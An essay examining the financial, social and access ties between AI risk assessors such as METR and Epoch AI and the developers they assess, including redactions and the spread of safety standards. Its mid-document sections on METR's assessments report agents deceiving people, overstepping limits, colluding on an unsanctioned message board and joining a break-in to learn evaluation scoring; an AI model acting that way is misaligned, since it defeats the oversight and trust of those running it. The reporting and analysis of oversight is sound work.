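METR passes the first test. Its 2024 tax return shows no income from services, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Epoch AI would not pass, since it lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Redwood's 2024 revenue was too small for developers to have paid it much that year.

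Company gifts are harder to judge. Developers give METR free use of their models, which METR calls "significant free tokens", for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR does not state the value of this access. If a developer withdrew it, METR would have to buy it or do less work, so an assessor might worry about losing access much as it would about losing a grant. However, several developers provide tokens, and an assessor needs some way to use a developer's model to test it.

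METR now refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its donation page. In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from developers' staff as long as they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Based on its 2024 donations, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million from people whose employers it was assessing. The much stricter new rule gives up a source of funding, and METR said in the same post that it competes with AI companies for researchers and that a lack of money limited its hiring.

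The ban covers gifts that an employee tells a fund to make to METR. It does not obviously cover an employee's contribution to a pooled fund whose manager later chooses to give to METR. Former employees are also free to give.

METR does worst on the fourth test, donors' shareholdings, because its funding page does not disclose them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant came from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Either man may have sold his shares since. Neither investment shows that METR has treated Anthropic gently, but an outsider judging METR's independence would want to know what shares its donors hold.

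An assessor can also own shares in the industry it assesses. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that it will then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch therefore gains financially when the industry it measures does well.

### Does Good Ventures' stake tie METR to Anthropic?

One version of the criticism concerns Moskovitz and Tuna rather than Tallinn or Schmidt. The claim is that METR depends on Anthropic because Good Ventures owns part of Anthropic and funds METR. This is right only if Good Ventures has such a stake, its money reaches METR, and the amount is large enough that losing it would affect METR.

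The couple had a stake in Anthropic. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle that reinvests the returns. If so, they would no longer profit personally from those shares, although a rise in Anthropic's value could still leave more money for the causes they support.

It is unclear whether Good Ventures Foundation itself has owned any Anthropic shares. Its return for the year to June 2023 lists corporate stock alphabetically, with no entry for Anthropic between Ansys and Aon, but a foundation may report shares in a private company under "other investments", which came to $2.34 billion. Critics have clearer evidence of a shareholding in Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, which METR also assesses. The return lists $193 million of Alphabet shares.

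The evidence that Good Ventures or Coefficient funded METR is weaker. METR names neither among its donors, though its list ends with "many others". The clearest link is older and comes through the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. METR began as a team there and became a separate organisation around the end of 2023. Good Ventures paid the center $1.25 million in the year to June 2023 for research related to AI alignment, but the return does not show how much went to the team that became METR.

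Good Ventures has also supported the organisations behind both of METR's pooled funds. In the same year, it paid $769,680 for Longview's work on AI policy and pledged $1.59 million in general support to Effektiv Spenden. Together, these two gifts equal about 17 percent of METR's 2024 donations. METR probably received far less than that from them, and possibly nothing, because the first was for policy work and the second could have paid for Effektiv Spenden's own staff.

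These records do not show how much Good Ventures money METR has received in total. Calculating that would require the pooled funds' accounts, showing who paid in and where each donor's money went, and foundation returns for 2025 and 2026. The records support the claim that an Anthropic shareholder funded METR's former parent and two organisations that run funds METR draws on. They do not show that METR depends on that shareholder, let alone on Anthropic.

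One personal tie was closer than any of these financial ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR but is no longer affiliated with it. According to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A search for grants would not show an unpaid advisory role, and outsiders know about his financial interest mainly because METR chose to publish it.

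### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

The best-documented failure of disclosure in the field involved money from a developer rather than a donor. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, original mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved under 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

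In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly that many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems so it could check OpenAI's results.

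The omission harmed contributors, who had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and people reading about o3's score, who did not know that OpenAI had seen the test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The case also shows that editorial independence has limits, because Epoch could have controlled every word of its paper and still misled readers by leaving out one fact.

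Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath and in two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, but gives no amounts. Other funders have since paid for some of the work. Coefficient gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot for a set of unsolved problems that December.

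### Who funds the AI Evaluator Forum?

By late 2026, the argument over independence had moved from individual assessors to assessors as a group. In an open letter on the conditions for embedded assessors, the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard, called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. On 28 November, Bak-Coleman replied by asking who funds the forum's 12 members.

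Bak-Coleman answers with a set of diagrams showing financial and career links between AI companies, their investors, effective altruist charities and the members. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and the Georgetown center that Good Ventures funds. Bak-Coleman concludes that staff move freely among the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity paid their inspectors.

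The diagrams are good evidence that the members belong to a small and closely connected world, but weaker evidence of dependence, because a line between two names doesn't show how much money passed or how long ago. Bak-Coleman treats the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception to the pattern of effective altruist money, yet Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists a $27,472 payment to the center for a fellowship related to AI risks. A diagram could use the same line for that payment as for Redwood's $36 million. Bak-Coleman says the diagrams are not exhaustive and were made with extensive help from AI, and welcomes corrections.

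Bak-Coleman expected two replies, and both have some force. One is that billionaires such as Moskovitz have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, which Fortune's account supports. The other is that former employees of AI companies have sold their shares or changed their views. He responds that neither reply affects the structure, and that an assessor must both be independent and appear so to the public. This seems right as a point about trust, but it makes the charge very hard to answer, since an assessor whose findings were all correct could still fail that test.

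### Money that depends on stock listings

These ties could soon become much stronger. Smith reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger calculates that if donors spent 10 percent of that a year, annual giving would be "$40-ish billion", four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

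Both assumptions could be wrong. If the listings do not happen, or investors value the companies at half as much, the money shrinks accordingly. The assumed spending rate is also fairly high. American foundations have to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investments a year, which would give $18.5 billion, and Good Ventures paid out about 7.7 percent in the year to June 2023, which would give $28 billion. None of this money is set aside for AI risk assessors. It would go to every cause the new donors care about, and Coefficient itself gives a great deal to global health and animal welfare.

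Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates the case for METR, which refuses staff gifts, but it could become true of assessors that depend on Coefficient's grants. Smith says Anthropic executives favour Coefficient, although Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Outside donors gave Coefficient $200 million or more in 2025, Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026). That was probably at least a fifth of Coefficient's giving that year, because it expected to give $2 billion in 2026 and by September had already more than doubled its 2025 spending. A Coefficient grant therefore no longer necessarily comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and an assessor's funding page may not show who supplied the money.

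*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how such giving could bias oversight without anyone planning it. Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and an interest in the company's success, so their separate donations might favour the same kinds of overseer. The post acknowledges that thousands of employees hold different views and that some may fund Anthropic's critics, but argues that the effect can occur without unanimity if enough of them agree. This is the same selection effect, with many donors instead of one. It is still a prediction, and outsiders would struggle to check it quickly. If a foundation filed on Good Ventures' timetable, a grant it made in January 2027 might not appear in a tax return until May 2028. An employee's personal gift would not appear under the employee's name in any public return.

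## What the published assessments and access agreements show

Financial records can show who was in a position to influence an assessor, but not whether anyone did. Signs of influence would have to be in the assessments themselves, and METR has published enough of them to make a search worthwhile. Developers deserve as much scrutiny as donors, because they decide what METR may see and how much of it the public may read.

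### One assessment from start to finish

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents working inside a developer escape its control. METR had asked for funding for this sort of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), saying the research would "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking".

The assessment could start only with the developers' consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations typically happen because a company opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

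The four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how they use AI agents themselves. Few assessors get this much access. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update a system without letting outsiders assess it again.

In return, METR has to keep developers' information confidential. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do some task. Developers would presumably share less without these rules, but under them a METR researcher who finds something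 alarming inside a company has few ways to tell the public, except in a report that the company may be able to redact.

Developers run a risk when they share sensitive information with assessors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and in May METR caught attackers probing its systems. METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

In the report, METR asked what agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the attempt would succeed against the company's safeguards. To answer the first question, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

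On the second question, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. On the third question, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

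METR had to use judgment to interpret these answers. Starting a small unauthorised operation takes mostly technical skill and a willingness to overstep, and METR had seen both in the agents. Hiding a large one from a company that is looking for it takes stealth and strategy, where the agents were weak. This fits METR's conclusion that the agents could plausibly start a small operation but could not hide a large one, and its warning that more robust operations would become substantially more plausible within months. A more alarmed team might have given a lot of weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, to which METR gave little.

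Developers may also see findings early, and some details never reach the public. For example, METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before publishing its evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted: details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not check this themselves.

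Outsiders had a little more evidence in March 2026, when METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix on the differences between them. Publishing both versions is a useful practice because a finding that softens between drafts is one of the few traces that pressure could leave.

### The break-in and two verdicts on Anthropic

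After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated their conduct. Its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

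In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, says that METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Another team therefore could not repeat the analysis exactly. Cotra still thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as a METR employee.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because safeguards or training worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident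 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The public version left out examples that had made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have been too reassured.

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given use of them.

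Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

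That spread leaves a lot to judgement. A figure of 1.1 means the past twelve months brought about thirteen months of progress at the old rate, only a slight speed-up, while 2.9 means they brought almost three years' worth. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so a sceptical team and a frightened one could each have honestly published a different, defensible number.

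METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which Brinsa quotes. The public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic suspected this was an overestimate but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which people who had read only the public report could not have noticed.

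METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

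METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

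News coverage also leaves out qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) includes a summary that describes Anthropic as developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago and omits the qualification about well-specified tasks.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded assessors. The assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei cited the government supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for other companies.

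On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the material and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, which it pays, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

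Six METR employees received desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see on the company's internal systems. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it has defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

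As written, this is better for METR than the terms of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. How much better depends on how difficult cases are handled, because a company that interprets a narrow category broadly can redact almost as much. Letting a neutral third party settle disputes would fix this without making any secrets public.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement, because it made the commitment unilaterally and no regulator guarantees METR's access. Ending it just after a critical report would look terrible, which gives METR some protection while politicians and journalists are paying attention. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence. If a government guaranteed access, developers could no longer withdraw it when they disliked the results.

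*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that assessors working inside a developer may soften their findings if they depend on it for future work or become close to its staff. It recommends settling independence, access, security and legal protection in the agreement, and letting assessors request more access when they find something unexpected. It also cautions against giving the developer too much control over assessors' notes and records. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the new embedded evaluations.

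### METR's rules on conflicts of interest

METR asks its staff to apply the reasonable-outsider test. It also promises to mitigate conflicts of interest "where possible" and, in each assessment, to disclose any that remain. It avoids two obvious conflicts by refusing gifts from frontier developers' employees and payment for its assessments.

Social conflicts of interest are harder to manage. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR can keep a staff member off a particular report, but it cannot reasonably ask staff to end their friendships. Readers learn from the disclosure that the ties exist, but they cannot tell how far to discount the findings because of them.

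Anthropic also has criteria for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial criteria, apart from the free tokens. Its operational independence is more doubtful because six of its people now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

### Do the findings lean?

If fear of developers shaped METR's work, its findings should flatter them, whereas fear of disappointing donors worried about AI risk should make the findings alarming. The published results can be read as consistent with either influence.

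In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a 2025 trial, METR had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer over their work when they could use AI tools, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

| Date | METR's finding | For the developer | Effect on alarm |
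|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent | Unwelcome | Lowers it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report presents its evidence clearly, in general | Welcome | Lowers it |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's report on automated research does not support its conclusion | Unwelcome | Raises it |
| May 2026 | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation | Unwelcome | Raises it |
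| May 2026 | Agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation | Welcome | Lowers it |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment in July was probably low | Welcome | Lowers it |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment | Unwelcome | Raises it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Mixed | Raises it |

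METR clearly publishes some findings that a developer would dislike and some that would reassure a donor worried about AI risk. Beyond that, the table is less informative than it looks, because its last two columns nearly always vary together. A finding that embarrasses a developer usually also makes AI look more dangerous, so an assessor afraid of displeasing its donors would publish many of the same findings as one unafraid of developers.

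The 2025 trial is the exception. METR published it even though the result was awkward for companies selling AI tools to programmers and suggested that the feared acceleration of research was further off than many people thought. But the result applied to the tools of early 2025, and METR's later work points in the other direction. By October 2026 it estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic. The later estimate does not refute the trial, because the trial measured how long individuals took to complete tasks and the estimate concerns a company's rate of progress.

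METR's treatment of weak evidence is a better test of its impartiality than the headline results. In May it discounted a staff survey that Anthropic had used to support a reassuring conclusion, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier METR research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. In November it had informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, although it would have made a striking headline. It was sceptical of self-reports whether they pointed towards safety or danger, which one would not expect from an organisation that mainly wanted to frighten people.

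Anthropic has not visibly punished METR for criticism. After the harsh review in May, it gave METR extensive private data from August and employee-like access in October. This evidence covers only one developer during a few months of intense public scrutiny, and a company under less pressure might behave differently.

Access also affects which companies appear in the record. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did the other three without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and none of an equivalent report from Google or Meta. Developers that give METR access receive much more published criticism than those that don't, so the number of critical findings about a company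 partly depends on how open it has been.

Researchers can work without permission, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that those who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

None of this rules out a selection effect. Suppose METR were one of the five teams that the worried donor picked out of twenty. It would still report honestly, and some of its results would be reassuring, because even a pessimistic team finds that today's models cannot do certain things. Its table would therefore look much like the one above. To detect the selection, a reader would need to know what the other fifteen teams, which never saw this evidence, would have concluded from it.

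Every entry in the table concerns what AI agents can do or whether developers can control them, so the table's balance is also not evidence of how subjects were chosen.

As a partial test, a few competent people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe could still review Anthropic's unredacted data on acceleration to see whether they also arrive at roughly two. If they settled on 1.2, METR's outlook would partly explain its higher estimate. Anthropic would have to agree to this, and so far it has kept most of the important evidence from everyone except METR.

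### Can METR check Anthropic?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, is too small and has no power.

Gyges considers closeness the most serious objection. Financial auditors and the managers who control their careers have to avoid personal ties to the people being audited. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under that standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This seems a good idea even if one rejects Gyges's other arguments, because METR's current policy leaves it to judge its own conflicts.

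Gyges makes the same point about money, starting with the free tokens. METR's recent funding, Gyges says, includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but concedes that there is no proof. If the $10 million was part of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026, it made up about 14 percent of the total, a loss METR would notice but could survive.

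Gyges notes that METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a handful of METR's staff work on evaluations. The six embedded evaluators are far too few to watch everything Anthropic does, but the equivalent of two and a half people was enough to find that the company had publicly understated its own acceleration. A small team can check particular claims well, but it can't provide the continuous supervision that the banking comparison implies.

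Gyges ranks METR's lack of power last, though it is probably the strongest of the three objections. A bank supervisor works for the government, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision or choose its supervisor. METR's staff, however, know that Anthropic can send them away. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, and has done so, but it cannot order the company to stop anything. Gyges accuses Amodei of using the comparison to bank supervisors to undermine real regulation. The article offers no direct evidence of that motive, but the comparison does fail on METR's lack of power.

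The closeness that worries Gyges extends beyond METR. An interview study by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) discusses close ties across the field and the worry that it has become a "monoculture". A monoculture makes a second opinion less valuable. If two assessors each miss a flaw 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If they learned the same methods from the same people and make the same mistakes, both will miss it 20 percent of the time, and a government that hired both would learn no more than if it had hired one.

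The usual reply is that expertise is scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, such as when a model behaves well only during training. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess. Many people with this knowledge have worked at a developer or alongside people who did. A rule strict enough to exclude everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave assessors who are independent but easy to fool.

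The reply is sound for the next year or two, but developers are partly responsible for the scarcity, because people learn how frontier systems fail by working with them, and developers decide who gets to do that. Cotra proposes that assessors publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that scientists from other backgrounds can form their own views and judge the assessors too. Such scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but would gain much less from moving fast than a developer's employees would. In November, Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence these scientists would have needed.

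## How nonprofits' drafts become safety standards

Besides judging developers, nonprofits write some of the rules that developers promise to follow. The most influential is probably a 2023 proposal by METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals. It set out what a developer should promise before its models become dangerous.

### Responsible scaling, from METR to Seoul

METR described the basic components of "responsible scaling policies" on 26 September 2023. Such a policy states which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or enlarging its models until the safeguards improve. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen until the developer can reliably block such requests. People who disagree about whether models will soon have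 that ability can still agree on the promise.

Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier, but its announcement credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Anthropic's main addition was a scale of "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling pathogens.

The British government took up the idea within weeks. In October 2023, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, it published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which listed "responsible capability scaling" among nine recommended practices. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced.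 Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

| METR, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: signs of dangerous capability that would make further scaling unsafe | Thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Companies may define thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or by other factors |
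| Protections: the safeguards needed to contain the danger | Mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds | Little |
| Evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs | Risk assessment across the model's life cycle | Wider scope |
| Response: readiness to pause if safeguards fall behind | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Signatories commit to this only "in the extreme" |
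| Accountability: outsiders can verify and criticise | Explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment, "if at all" | Much weaker |

The Seoul text kept the sequence of steps almost intact, but not the part about outside scrutiny. A company could comply with the last row by stating that it involves no outsiders. Any METR donors who hoped their money would secure a role for outside assessors got very little of one.

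In October 2023 Siméon Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, criticized METR's proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that ordinary risk management starts by deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that these policies skipped that step. The Seoul text does mention intolerable risk. Campos may have persuaded someone, or British officials may have already known how other industries manage risk.

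If two documents share an unusual phrase or list, one writer probably read the other, or both used a common source. Establishing who borrowed from whom takes further evidence, such as Anthropic's acknowledgement. Neither matching text nor an acknowledgement shows what governments would have adopted if METR had never written anything. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a May 2023 paper from a group led by Google DeepMind, had already proposed that developers use tests for dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to train or release a model. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was a co-author. Something like the Seoul commitments might well have appeared anyway, perhaps later and with other wording.

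The people involved were close. Good Ventures had funded the Alignment Research Center. Holden Karnofsky, who had ties to Open Philanthropy, METR and Anthropic, publicly argued for such policies in October 2023. No procedure required METR, Anthropic or the two governments to invite public comment before they published.

By February 2025, METR was keeping a list of published policies that included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It continued to help companies develop such policies, according to its autumn 2025 progress report, and in December 2025 it updated a separate document on what they have in common. Some of the agreement comes from developers having the same adviser, though readers may take it as a sign that many developers independently reached the same view.

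### RAND's security levels

A promise to withhold a dangerous model is worth little if someone can steal it. The valuable part is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, which ranks defences by the attacker they should stop:

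| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states' cyber forces |
| SL5 | Those forces' top-priority operations |

For each level, the report also lists benchmark measures, such as keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. According to the report, SL5 was out of reach at the time and would require help from national security agencies.

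RAND had released an interim version in autumn 2023, so security specialists had some months to respond. Part of Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift to RAND went into a research fund that could pay for work like this, though it may not have paid for this report. Lahav also had a commercial interest, having co-founded Irregular, a security firm that stands to gain if developers must buy better security.

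The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level, from SL2 to SL4, for each dangerous capability. However, DeepMind explains in a note that it is referring to RAND's security principles and not the concrete measures, citing RAND's warning that the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

In RAND's report, "SL3" is a goal with a list of things to do, but DeepMind's policy uses it more as a statement of which attackers the company hopes to stop. If an auditor found that DeepMind lacked half of RAND's measures, the finding would be important for judging the company's security but would not show that it had broken its policy.

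This is better evidence of influence than the Seoul text, because DeepMind names its source. Still, Anthropic's September 2023 policy already required protection against theft by non-state attackers before the company could train its next class of model. RAND supplied shared terms for an idea that at least one developer had already put into practice.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

Unlike METR's proposal and RAND's levels, which are for developers, AEF-1 is a standard that assessors wrote for assessors. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The first named author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance, and others work for METR, SecureBio and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Donors paid many of their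 salaries.

AEF-1's independence clauses are mostly about the developer, which it calls the "system provider". Section 2.2 requires that the provider did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and a checklist covers specific ones, such as equity and simultaneous employment. According to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the conditions also cover recusal and pay that depends on the result.

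AEF-1 allows some payment by developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, follows the standard and asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments. METR also follows it but takes no payment for risk assessments. Assessors that follow AEF-1 can therefore have quite different financial relationships with developers, and readers have to look at the answers on a completed checklist to see what the relationship is.

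Evaluators should at minimum be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally also examine its internal workings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* says they should also have enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio requests versions without safety filters so that it can measure what a model could do if someone got around them. It tells readers when it thinks its access was inadequate.

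The transparency clauses cover what readers need to interpret a result. Under its version, SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and how long it had access to the model. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also discloses whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

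Wording can also change as it spreads. SecureBio's principles repeat AEF-1's phrase "organizational or financial control" but apply it to "any AI developers" instead of only the one being assessed. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) widened the rule again, calling for no frontier company to own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The letter would also limit redactions to a fixed period and a few critical interests. Two months later, METR still had to accept an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

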